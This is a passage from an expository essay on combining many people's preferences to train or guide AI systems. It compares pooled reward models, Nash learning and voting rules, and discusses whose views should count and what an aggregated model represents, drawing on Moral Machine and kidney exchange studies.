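If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(k) when there are many options. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to win comparisons against rival models, achieves this limit. For pooling, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D(k)²:

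| k | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Pooling, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

They also prove that pooling's distortion is always above D(k) with three or more options, and at least about k when k is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* gives a guarantee of about 10 for Borda count when k = 10. This suggests that pooling's true worst case is closer to k than to D(k)² when raters compare all pairs equally often.

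Some loss is unavoidable because different populations can give the same answers. Suppose k = 5 and a fifth of the raters give option A a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The rest give A 0 and every other option 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, and every other option's is 0.08. But A wins only about half of its comparisons with each other option, because the large group's slight preference for the other options offsets the small group's strong preference for A. The other options also win half of their comparisons with each other. Nothing in the pooled data distinguishes A, so a method can pick it only by chance.

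The penalty for moving away from the original model makes pooling's worst case much worse. For example, suppose k = 10 and there are three possible answers. All but one in 5,000 raters give C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.1 and B a utility of 0. The rest give B a utility of 1 and A and C a utility of 0. The raters compare A with C and B with C, but almost never A with B.

C wins nearly every time. But B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000, while A beats C only 2.2 times, because B has a few devoted supporters. The pooled fit therefore scores B above A. If the original model almost never answers C, the penalty prevents training from moving it to C, and it learns to answer B instead. B's average utility is 0.0002, while A's is 0.1, 500 times higher.

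Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with k. If the choice of which answers to pair is also skewed, the loss has no limit, even for a fixed k. Nash learning's limit remains D(k) in all these cases. However, the example depends on raters mostly seeing an answer that the original model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooling can be when the comparisons come from the original model's own answers, as is common. All their limits assume that consistency measures strength of preference equally well for everyone.

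The same results apply to public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, pools the votes by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them. Under Gölz and colleagues' bounds, the top-ranked language model could be considerably less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

Keeping track of who gave which answers would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, in linear models and under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across a population. One comparison per person can't distinguish general indifference from an even split between camps with strong opposing preferences. When each person answers twice, the camps appear as a correlation between the two answers.

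### Separate reward models and what can be averaged

A developer who records the raters' identities can fit a reward model for each rater and then combine the models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to learn several reward models from limited data. One learns a common representation of answers, and the other groups similar raters and fits a model to each group. In both, sharing across more raters reduces random error because there are more answers to learn from, but it misrepresents raters who differ from the rest.

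Park and colleagues also propose two ways to produce a single system. The first combines the individual reward models using rules from social choice theory. The second combines the raters' opinions directly, without reward models, and each opinion is expressed as probabilities. For the second method, they add a mechanism that makes honest reporting the raters' best strategy.

The mean of several reward models' parameters makes sense only if the parameters refer to the same things. Suppose that a shared neural network turns every answer y into a list of features φ(y), and that each rater i has a separate list of weights w_i. The rater's score for the answer is

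r_i(y) = w_i · φ(y)

This is the linear model from the Moral Machine, except that the network learns the features instead of a researcher choosing them. Since φ(y) is the same for every rater, averaging the raters' weights still averages their scores.

When each rater has a separate network, averaging the networks' parameters can fail even if two raters agree completely. For example, suppose two tiny networks both score an answer by its first feature minus its second. The first network stores the first feature in unit 1 and the second in unit 2, with output weights of 1 and −1. The second network stores the features the other way round, with output weights of −1 and 1. Averaging the two gives a network whose output weights are both zero, so it scores every answer zero.

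With separate networks, a developer can average the scores instead of the parameters, or use each network to rank the answers and then apply a voting rule. Averaging raises the question of whether the networks' scores are on comparable scales. Voting avoids this question but requires every network to evaluate every answer. That is easier in training than in a car with failed brakes, because the developer can do the voting in advance and train a single language model on the results.

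Halpern and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a fully separate model for each user, because most people supply too few comparisons. Current methods instead describe each user by a short code or by weights on common reward components, estimated from a handful of choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) presents one such method, mainly to adapt a system to individual users, but the method also produces the weights that parameter averaging needs. It can miss unusual views, because no choice of weights can represent a person's concern for a quality that the common components don't cover.

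Dai and Fleisig use the same linear form in their proposal for judging reward models by requirements from social choice theory. Their version of unanimity covers answers and people absent from the training data. If everyone in the population scores one answer above another by more than some margin, the group's model should do so too. The mean of the whole population's vectors meets this requirement. It also meets their version of the rule that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each alternative, but only because they replace the majority with the average lead. In the grant example, that version would favour the answer rejected in 59 per cent of choices.

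### Training a model to win comparisons

Language-model training has a counterpart to voting that doesn't require a model of each person's preferences. For each pair of answers, it uses the share of raters who prefer one to the other, without reducing these shares to one score per answer. It is based on a voting rule called the maximal lottery, which assigns a probability to each option instead of selecting a single option.

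The rule treats the choice as a game between two players. Each picks an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer wins points from the other equal to the majority's margin. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that never loses points on average, whatever the other player does.

In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against an opponent who always picks A, the lottery breaks even on average, because it gains seven votes when it picks C and loses one when it picks B, but picks B seven times as often. The same holds against an opponent who always picks B or always picks C. Borda count selects C, the option the lottery is least likely to pick.

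If one option beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the colour example, it picks blue whether or not green is on the list. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour the rule partly because other work has shown that it is the only rule of its kind to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilities. Exact copies of an option don't affect the lottery, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

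Nobody can list every possible answer of a language model, so developers can't compute the lottery directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a way to approach it through training:

1. Fit a preference model to the pooled comparisons. It takes a prompt and two answers together and estimates the share of raters who would prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle.
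2. Have the language model and an opponent each answer the same prompt.
3. Use the preference model to estimate how likely the language model's answer is to win.
4. Adjust the language model to raise this probability, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.
5. Update the opponent and repeat until neither side can improve by changing its answers.

The end point is a Nash equilibrium. In one version, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current language model and the original one. In another, the opponent uses an average of the language model's past parameters. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without the penalty and with a limited set of answers, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. They also show that raters with no preference do no harm if they choose at random, so developers should vary which answer comes first.

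The equilibrium also explains the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found. At equilibrium, the trained model wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. A model with far lower average utility couldn't win that often against this rival, because strong preferences make raters' choices more predictable. Pooling doesn't have this guarantee because it fits scores to whichever comparisons are most common.

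Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They simulated raters who chose between red, blue and green, generated 2,048 comparisons for each test, and trained one copy of the model by RLHF and another by a method similar to Nash learning:

| Simulated raters | RLHF | Maximal-lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
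| The same five, with green added | Red | Blue |
| Three raters whose majorities form a cycle | Green | Each colour about a third of the time |

Where the table lists a single colour, that colour had a probability close to 1. In the cycle, all three colours had the same Borda score, so random variation in training determined RLHF's choice of green. The experiment confirms the theory in a setting with one prompt, three possible answers and raters who never make mistakes. It provides no evidence about real disagreement over long answers.

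Other tests come closer to practical use. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* includes an experiment on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simply training a model against itself may be unstable, proposes a more stable version called Nash Prox, and applies it to large language models. Performance on such tasks shows that the training works, but not whether the result treats groups of raters with different values better than pooling does.

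A maximal lottery can give different answers to the same question. This wouldn't be new, since language models already choose their words partly at random. But when raters' preferences form a cycle, there is always another answer that most raters prefer to the one the user receives, and the user can't tell this from one reply. That may be harmless for a question about a favourite colour, but it is harder to justify for medical or legal advice, where two people with the same problem could receive conflicting recommendations.

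The randomness also doesn't give minorities a proportionate share of the answers. In the 23-voter example, B gets 64 per cent of the probability although 39 per cent of voters rank it first, and C gets 9 per cent although 26 per cent rank it first. When one answer beats each of the others, the lottery always picks it, even if the majority is 51 per cent. In the colour example, a system that followed the lottery would answer "blue" every time, although two of the five raters put blue last and none put red last. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard RLHF's choice of red as counterintuitive, but one could defend it as a compromise.

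Nash learning would not help the low-income students either. Only 41 per cent of the choices are for the answer that mentions the grant, so a model trained to win comparisons would learn to leave the grant out, as the pooled reward model did.

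## Whose preferences count, and for how much

In the college-application example, the low-income students lost under pooling and under Nash learning because they made up only a fifth of the people asked. If the company had asked equal numbers of high-income and low-income students, and their preferences had been the same as before, 63 per cent of the choices would have been for the answer that mentions the grant, and both methods would have selected it.

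Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of who is included "standing". He separates it from measurement, which is how designers find out each person's views, and from aggregation, which is how they combine them. He argues that designers must settle all three themselves, because a system can't learn from people until somebody decides which people to include. Elections have the same problem. In the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

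A designer decides whom to ask, how much weight to give each person's preferences, and what to do about people whom the system affects but who have no say.

### Who answered the questions

The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers who visited its website. About a quarter of the 2.3 million users gave usable details about themselves. Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*, counts 586,000 people in this group, aged 15 to 75, and 27 per cent of them were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as settling what society wants, though they think the sample is close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. These early adopters are the likely passengers, but the cars also affect pedestrians, who could be anyone.

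A designer can partly correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it. To raise women from 27 to 50 per cent, for example, they would multiply each woman's weight by 1.85 and everyone else's by 0.68. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents in this way to match census data on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the average preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. They also found that each average preference had the same direction among men and women, and across groups that differed in age, education, income, politics or religion.

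This is reassuring about broad tendencies, but a car's decision can also depend on how strong each preference is. Two samples might both favour the young over the old and larger groups over smaller ones, yet disagree about whether to save one child or two elderly people. Reweighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as those that make some people more likely to enjoy a website about fatal accidents.

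*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used paid workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the largest possible number of transplants, and the researchers wanted to use people's moral judgments to choose between solutions that tie.

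The researchers first asked 100 workers to name four patient attributes that a kidney allocation policy should consider and four it should not. They kept the three most popular categories: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They left out having dependants, which came fourth with 18 mentions against 44 for general health. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably helped it come first. Another 289 workers then compared eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These workers couldn't express a view about dependants, because the first group's answers and the researchers' cut-off had excluded that attribute.

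Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 comparisons in a Bradley–Terry model, which gave each type of patient a score. When simulations used the scores to break ties, the highest-ranked patients (young, healthy and rarely drinking) were matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Without the scores, every type had about a 62 per cent chance of a match. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The 289 workers were 37 years old on average, and the oldest was 70, the same age as the older patients they were judging.

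The scores also show why agreement among the people asked is a poor measure of how much an outcome matters. The top patient scored 1 and the second 0.24, so about 81 per cent of people would choose the first over the second, but this doesn't mean that saving the first is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues thought that using such scores to measure social benefit was arguably the study's main limitation. Freedman and colleagues raised the same concern and tested it by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993. The matches hardly changed, because the algorithm only used the scores to break ties. The gaps between scores would matter a great deal in a system that weighed saving one patient against saving two.

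The 23 participants in the food-donation study came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. All had experience of the system, but the people who eat the food were not a separate group, so their interests depended largely on how others judged their needs.

A developer who hires people to rate a language model chooses both the raters and the standard they apply, and most of the model's users have no part in rating it. Collecting feedback from users includes more people, but these users select themselves, as visitors to the Moral Machine did. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A vocal minority repeatedly taught it to be obscene, although many other people did not want this.

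### Counting people, answers or countries

Tay's users gained influence by sending more messages. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle and suggests that giving everyone an equal say might have worked better. Pooling people's data also gives more influence to those who contribute more, unless the designer corrects for it. Averaging vectors of length one gives each person one vector of the same size, and voting gives each person one ranking. A designer can also treat each country as a single voter, as Baharav et al. and Chandak et al. did in their tests on Moral Machine data.

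The choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a designer asks people in three countries whether a car should spare younger or older pedestrians:

| Country | Inhabitants | People asked | Spare the younger | Spare the older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 million | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 70 million | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 10 million | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Everybody answers the same way every time. Most people complete one session of 13 questions, but the 40 people in country A who want to spare the older pedestrians complete three sessions each. Support for sparing the younger then depends on what the designer counts:

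| Equal weight for each | Support for sparing the younger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person asked | 57% | Younger |
| Answer | 34% | Older |
| Country | 47% | Older |
| Inhabitant, represented by the people asked in the same country | 44% | Older |

Counting answers is the hardest of these to defend, because it gives more weight to people with more time to spare. A designer who knows who gave which answers can correct this by dividing the weight of each answer by the number of answers its author gave, which restores the 57 per cent. Freedman and colleagues didn't need this correction because each of their workers compared all 28 possible pairs once. Visitors to the Moral Machine could complete as many sessions as they liked or leave in the middle of one. When Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis with only each visitor's first completed session, the direction and order of the average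 preferences stayed the same, so the most active visitors don't seem to have distorted the overall results.

A better argument for counting countries is that counting people can let the countries with the most respondents decide everything, so smaller cultures may never get their way. Baum compares this with the US Senate, which gives every state two seats to protect small states from large ones. But this protection makes individuals' influence very unequal. Awad and colleagues calculated average preferences for 130 countries, with between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. If those countries counted equally, each respondent from the smallest group would have more than 4,400 times as much influence as one from the largest.

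The result also depends on where the borders are. If country A split into two countries, each with the same mix of opinions, support for sparing the younger pedestrians would rise from 47 to 50 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Country weights also don't help a minority spread evenly across the world, because it would be outnumbered in every country.

Weighting by population treats inhabitants equally and corrects for the website's greater popularity in some places, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few people. In the example, ten respondents represent 70 million people. If two of the six who wanted to spare the older pedestrians had chosen the younger ones instead, support for sparing the younger would have risen from 44 to 58 per cent.

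A designer doesn't always need one model for the whole world. Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters of countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan than in the one dominated by Latin American countries. Self-driving cars could follow a different model in each country, which would reduce conflict between countries but not within them.

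Designers often decide whose preferences count, and for how much, without noticing. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on combining people's views, often implicitly. A developer who has records of each person's identity and country could calculate the result under several weightings and see whether it changes.

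### Whether consistency deserves extra weight

Raw averaging gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their fitted vectors are longer. Whether they should have that extra influence depends partly on why the designer is consulting people. Baum distinguishes several reasons, including that fairness requires giving people a say in decisions that affect them, and the hope that a crowd will find better answers than an individual.

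Giving reliable people extra weight makes sense if the designer is looking for a correct answer. Suppose that one of two options, A or B, is right, and that both are equally likely beforehand. One person judges such questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and three others do so 60 per cent of the time, all independently. The first person chooses A and the other three choose B. The probability of these choices is 0.9 × 0.4³ = 0.058 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.022 if B is right. A is therefore 2.7 times as likely as B to be right, although three of the four people chose B.

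Preference models measure how often people agree with themselves, not how often they are right. Awad and colleagues point out that a visitor to the Moral Machine could weigh all nine factors in the experiment or follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car drive straight on. Someone who followed that rule would be perfectly consistent without considering who would die. The idea of a correct moral answer is also a problem. Baum notes that judging whether a crowd's answers are better requires an ethical standard that doesn't come from the crowd, and a designer who already had such a standard would have less need to ask.

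Consistency can also depend on how people read the questions. The Moral Machine showed its characters as icons, and visitors had to click to see a written description. Awad and colleagues found stronger average preferences among respondents who read the descriptions. Other visitors may sometimes have mistaken a doctor or an athlete for someone else, which would have made their answers noisier for reasons unrelated to their values. But the people who clicked may also have been more careful or felt more strongly. If so, the difference would support giving consistent people more weight.

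Strength of feeling is perhaps the best reason to give some people's preferences extra weight. Baum quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter "a minor, muddled preference of 60%". If scores were summed, the smaller group would win if its average margin between the two options were more than six times the larger group's. This is a reasonable way to treat a minority whose members have far more to lose. However, it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and Baum points out that some people hold values they refuse to trade at all. One person may want an absolute ban on heavy pollution, while another believes nobody should ever restrict how people drive. Both preferences would have infinite strength, in opposite directions. The designer could impose a maximum, but that would misrepresent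 both people.

If the aim is fairness, consistency seems mostly irrelevant. Elections count a hesitant voter's ballot in full, and a person who finds a dilemma hard may have understood it better than one who finds it easy. Giving consistent people more weight would also tend to penalise those who take many features into account, as Keswani and colleagues' kidney data suggested.

Inconsistent answers make a person's preferences harder to estimate, which is a good reason to ask more questions, but they don't make that person's wishes less important. A designer who wants strength of feeling to count could measure it separately, for example by giving everyone the same number of points to divide among the issues they care about.

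### People with more at stake

Fairness can justify unequal weights if a decision affects some people much more than others. A patient waiting for a kidney has more at stake than an online worker paid a dollar for a survey that takes about seven minutes. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their workers' scores in a real exchange, and say that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should be represented. But they add that the best mix of people is unclear. Medical training, for instance, doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

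The groups' weights can decide the outcome even when everyone involved has some stake. Suppose the food charity has to choose between a distant organisation in a poor area and a nearby one in a richer area. All three staff members and all eight people from recipient organisations favour the distant one, while the twelve volunteers and donors favour the nearby one:

| Weighting | Distant organisation | Nearby organisation |
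|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 11 | 12 |
| One vote per group | 2 | 2 |
| Double votes for people from recipient organisations | 19 | 12 |

The argument for the last row is that hungry people depend on the recipient organisations, whereas the volunteers would mainly save some driving. The argument against it is that the volunteers can stop driving if the system ignores them, and then nobody receives the food. People from recipient organisations also have competing interests, because each organisation could benefit from rules that favour its own clients.

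Asking only the people most affected can be worse than asking everybody equally. Baum considers a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to go. Driving faster shortens their journey, but the extra pollution harms people outside the car. Suppose that driving fast benefits each of two occupants by 10 units and harms each of 1,000 other people by 0.05 units. The occupants have by far the largest individual stakes, and if only they count, the car drives fast. But the total harm is 50 units and the total benefit is 20, so weighting everyone by their stake would make the car slow down. If the harm to each outsider were 0.01 units, the total harm would be 10. Weighting by stake would then let the car drive fast, while one vote per person would still slow it down.

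Weighting by stake therefore handles both cases sensibly if somebody can measure the stakes. The difficulty, as with the lengths of preference vectors, is that the designer has to compare gains and losses between people. People also have a reason to exaggerate their stake if it determines their influence. Broad categories such as patient or recipient are cruder measures of stake but easier to check.

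### Children, future people and animals

Some of those affected can't take part, or designers leave them out. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. The usual argument for excluding children from elections is that they lack the capacity for reasoned judgment, and the same argument applies to comparing kidney patients or fatal accidents. But excluding them can change the result. If children make up a quarter of the population, an option favoured by 48 per cent of adults and 60 per cent of children has 51 per cent support overall but loses when only adults count.

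People whose preferences are left out can still be treated well. In the Moral Machine data, the four characters that respondents spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Adults evidently cared about children's lives without needing children's input. Baum likewise thinks that excluding children may not matter much if their parents have a say. This argument is weaker where the generations disagree. His example is attitudes to gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people, whom younger people are generally more willing to accept.

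Nobody can ask future people what they prefer, and most of them have no parents alive today to speak for them. One option is to rely on present voters' concern for them, but measurements of that concern vary enormously. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount later gains and losses, which found rates from −6 per cent to infinity. At 3 per cent a year, saving a life in a hundred years counts for about a nineteenth as much as saving one today. At an infinite rate it counts for nothing, and at a negative rate it counts for more than saving one today.

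The other option is to appoint proxies, who answer as they think future people would. The designer then has to decide who the proxies are and how many votes they get. If they cast one vote for each of 80 billion future people, and the eight billion people alive now cast one each, the proxies would have about 91 per cent of the votes. A small group of living people would in effect make every decision, and nobody could check whether they were right about what future people will want. Giving the proxies a fixed share, such as a fifth of the votes, avoids this, but there is no obvious reason to choose any particular share. But giving future people no votes also sets their weight, at zero, and Baum warns that this could lead to extreme injustice between generations.

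Researchers can observe animals' behaviour or scan their brains, but it is hard to turn the results into a preference between two policies. Designers can more easily include animals' interests as a feature of the options. The Moral Machine did this with dogs and cats, whose lives counted for as much as the human respondents' answers implied. Sparing humans over pets was among the strongest preferences in the data. That may be the right priority in a car accident, but it shows how little protection such a feature gives animals when all the voters are human. Baum gives the example of a farm robot that learns its values only from people and so continues to mistreat livestock. An alternative is to set a minimum standard of animal welfare that no vote can override, but someone would have to choose the standard, and it would not come from the voters' preferences.

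Counting every individual equally also creates an incentive to change the number of individuals. Baum points out that if AI systems themselves had a vote, anyone able to copy them could outvote humanity. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers people who try to bias the result by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

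Baum concludes that the choice of who counts can matter more than whether a designer consults people at all. A designer who programs a fixed ethical theory instead, such as maximising welfare, still has to decide whether the welfare of animals and future people counts. He argues that designers who consult the public impose their own views less, but can't avoid doing so entirely. This is a substantial advantage in cases like the food charity, where designers can identify most of the people affected and ask many of them. It is smaller for a language model with users worldwide, most of whom the developer will never ask.

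## What the collective model can be said to represent

Choosing whom to ask and how to combine their answers does not explain why the people affected should accept the result. Because nobody has a formal specification of correct ethical principles, Noothigattu and colleagues follow earlier work on fairness in machine learning and settle for an "approximation as agreed upon by society". But their respondents never reached an agreement, since each person answered alone and a computer combined the answers. A designer could mean that the collective model estimates the right answer, measures total welfare, describes a typical or compromise view, or results from a fair procedure. How well averaging and voting work depends on which of these the designer means.

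### An estimate of the right answer

Suppose that moral questions have correct answers and that people see them imperfectly. Combining many views might then cancel individual mistakes, as Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues hoped in 2017. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns a majority vote between two options, under three conditions:

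1. One of the options is correct.
2. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is more than one half.
3. The voters' errors are independent.

If each voter independently has a probability p greater than one half of choosing the correct one of two options, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If p is less than one half, it falls towards 0.

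| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 11 voters right | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | almost 0% |

A similar result holds for averaging. If each voter's vector is the correct vector plus an independent error that averages zero, the mean of N vectors approaches the correct one as N grows, with a typical error proportional to 1/√N. Here the errors must balance in size as well as in number, because a few large ones can outweigh many small ones.

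Neither method removes an error that voters share. Suppose the correct weight on some feature is 1, and everybody overestimates it by 0.5 in addition to making individual errors with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 voters, the mean will typically lie within about 0.2 of 1.5. With 1.3 million, it will typically lie within about 0.002 of 1.5, so the estimate is more precise but still about 0.5 too high.

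Majorities have the same problem. Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time on four questions out of five, but a misleading detail in the fifth lowers this to 20 per cent. Each person is right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote among 1,001 people gets almost all of the ordinary questions right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy is 80 per cent, and adding more people can't raise it.

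Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the Moral Machine's questions mislead people. If a question describes one potential victim only as a doctor and the other only as homeless, respondents who must choose have only those labels to judge by. The format suggests that the labels matter morally and invites people to express a bias. If Jaques is right, many respondents err in the same direction, and collecting 40 million answers instead of a thousand does not reduce that error.

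The differences between countries also count against this reading. If people's errors were independent, they would nearly cancel out in an average over tens of thousands of people, and the national averages would be close. Yet the average strength of preferences such as sparing the young varies considerably between countries. Either something shifts the answers of whole groups, whether culture or the kind of person who visits the site, or there is no single correct answer to estimate.

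The crowd also disagrees with experts. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2020) reports that the public largely approves of sparing children at the expense of the elderly, whereas a German expert commission on automated vehicles ruled out any discrimination by age. Under the jury theorem, the crowd is almost certainly right if respondents are right about age more often than not, and almost certainly wrong if they are wrong more often than not. The theorem can't settle the disagreement, because we would need another way of finding the correct answer to know which condition holds.

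The case is better for questions of fact. Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to improve accuracy on questions of truthfulness, partly because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. Raters who judge whether a chatbot's answer contains a factual error are estimating something that others can check. When the same raters choose between two tactful answers to a question about abortion, others can't check their choice in the same way, but a reward model treats both kinds of judgment alike.

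Christian List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* distinguishes reaching consistent group judgments from reaching true ones. A summary model is always consistent, whereas majority voting can produce cycles. But if the individual models share errors, the summary model can be consistent and still be wrong.

### A measure of total welfare

A second defence of averaging is that it adds up how good or bad each outcome would be for everyone. The main theoretical support is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its premises for an AI system before criticising its use:

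1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of consistency conditions. A utility function U_i then describes person i, who always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.
2. The AI system's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everybody prefers one gamble to another, so does the system.
4. Everybody has the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are.

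It follows that the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w_nU_n(x)

where the weights are the same for every outcome x.

The proof uses the fact that when a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility for the combined gamble is halfway between their expected utilities for the two originals, and the same is true of the system. In the usual version of the theorem, the system must also be indifferent whenever everybody is, so its utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. The only functions of those utilities that preserve all such mixtures are weighted sums, apart from an added constant.

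The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial person who had an equal chance of becoming anyone would want to maximise average utility.

Parameter averaging has this form, since the summary model's score is the equally weighted average of the voters' scores. But equal weights are meaningful only if the utilities share a common unit. If U_i describes a person's preferences, so does 3U_i, because tripling all of that person's utilities changes none of their choices, even between gambles. Yet tripling them can change which option has the highest sum, just as lengthening one voter's parameter vector can.

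This problem is deeper than the one in fitting models to pairwise comparisons, where strong feelings and consistent answers look alike. Even a complete record of every choice a person would ever make doesn't provide a unit for comparing their gains with another person's losses, so somebody has to judge how the two compare. Some of these judgments are easy, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of someone who finds a mask inconvenient and someone else who would fall severely ill without that precaution. But they think every such comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't provide.

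Choice probabilities don't supply the comparison either, as the scores in Freedman and colleagues' kidney study showed. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a 0.9 chance that people prefer a young patient to an old one doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. The nine comes from one way of writing the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a positive strength s:

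P(young over old) = s_young / (s_young + s_old) = 0.9

The two strengths must then have a ratio of 9 to 1. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the same 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 1.28 rather than a ratio.

The 0.9 may reflect either disagreement between people or noise in each person's answers, and both can occur without anyone believing that one young patient matters more than two old ones. A system that used the ratio as a measure of value would save one young patient and let eight old ones die.

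It is also unclear whose welfare the scores describe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare, to which Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally, from judgments about what is best overall. Moral Machine visitors gave opinions about the deaths of strangers. Adding up their scores measures at best how strongly they held those opinions, and gives little information about what the victims lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a survey asking whether people would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, weighting the answers equally may serve the users' immediate welfare, but the answers leave out the story writers' claims and the law.

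The second premise also faces a moral objection. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. With equal weights and suitable units, giving it to the first patient has the same value as giving it to the second. A coin toss between them must then have that same value, because its expected utility is the average of the two. Anyone who believes that tossing a coin would be fairer than picking a patient has to reject the premise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have other reasons for denying that rational agents must satisfy the axioms.

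With two options, a majority vote gives the same answer as adding utilities if everyone has the same amount at stake. Colleagues choosing where to have lunch have roughly equal stakes, but a passenger and a distant taxpayer clearly don't.

### A typical view or a compromise

A designer could make the weaker claim that the collective model shows where a population's views are centred, though it may be that no voter holds the central view. Suppose a food charity has three voters. One cares only about the poverty of a recipient's clients, another only about closeness, and the third only about the time since the last donation. Their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which weighs all three considerations equally, as none of the voters does.

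The mean is still closer to each voter than the voters are to one another. It lies 55° from each of them, so by the earlier formula it agrees with each on 70 per cent of random pairs, whereas any two voters agree on 50 per cent. This advantage shrinks as the number of unrelated concerns grows. With ten voters and ten unrelated concerns, the mean agrees with each voter on 60 per cent of pairs, and with a hundred of each, on 53 per cent.

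Whether the mean picks a compromise depends on the options. Here the three voters choose among four recipients:

| Recipient | Poverty | Closeness | Time since last donation | Score in the summary model | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Every voter ranks one of A, B and C first, D second, and the other two equal last (the table splits the points for such ties). Borda count selects D, while the summary model ranks it last. If D had 4 on every feature instead of 2, both methods would select it. Borda count favours an option that nobody ranks low, even if voters would get little from it. Averaging selects the middle option only if it gives enough to make up for what each voter loses by not getting their favourite.

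Neither method can represent a voter who thinks that some feature must not count, because a weight of zero in a linear model means only that the voter doesn't mind either way. Suppose 99 of 100 people believe that age should never decide who gets a kidney, so their models give it a weight of zero, and one person gives youth a weight of 2. The mean weight is 0.02, so the summary model always picks the younger of two otherwise identical patients. Virtual democracy does the same, because 99 models score both patients equally and the remaining one breaks the tie. The German commission's rule about age is a prohibition, so a designer who wants to respect it has to add it to the collective model as a separate constraint.

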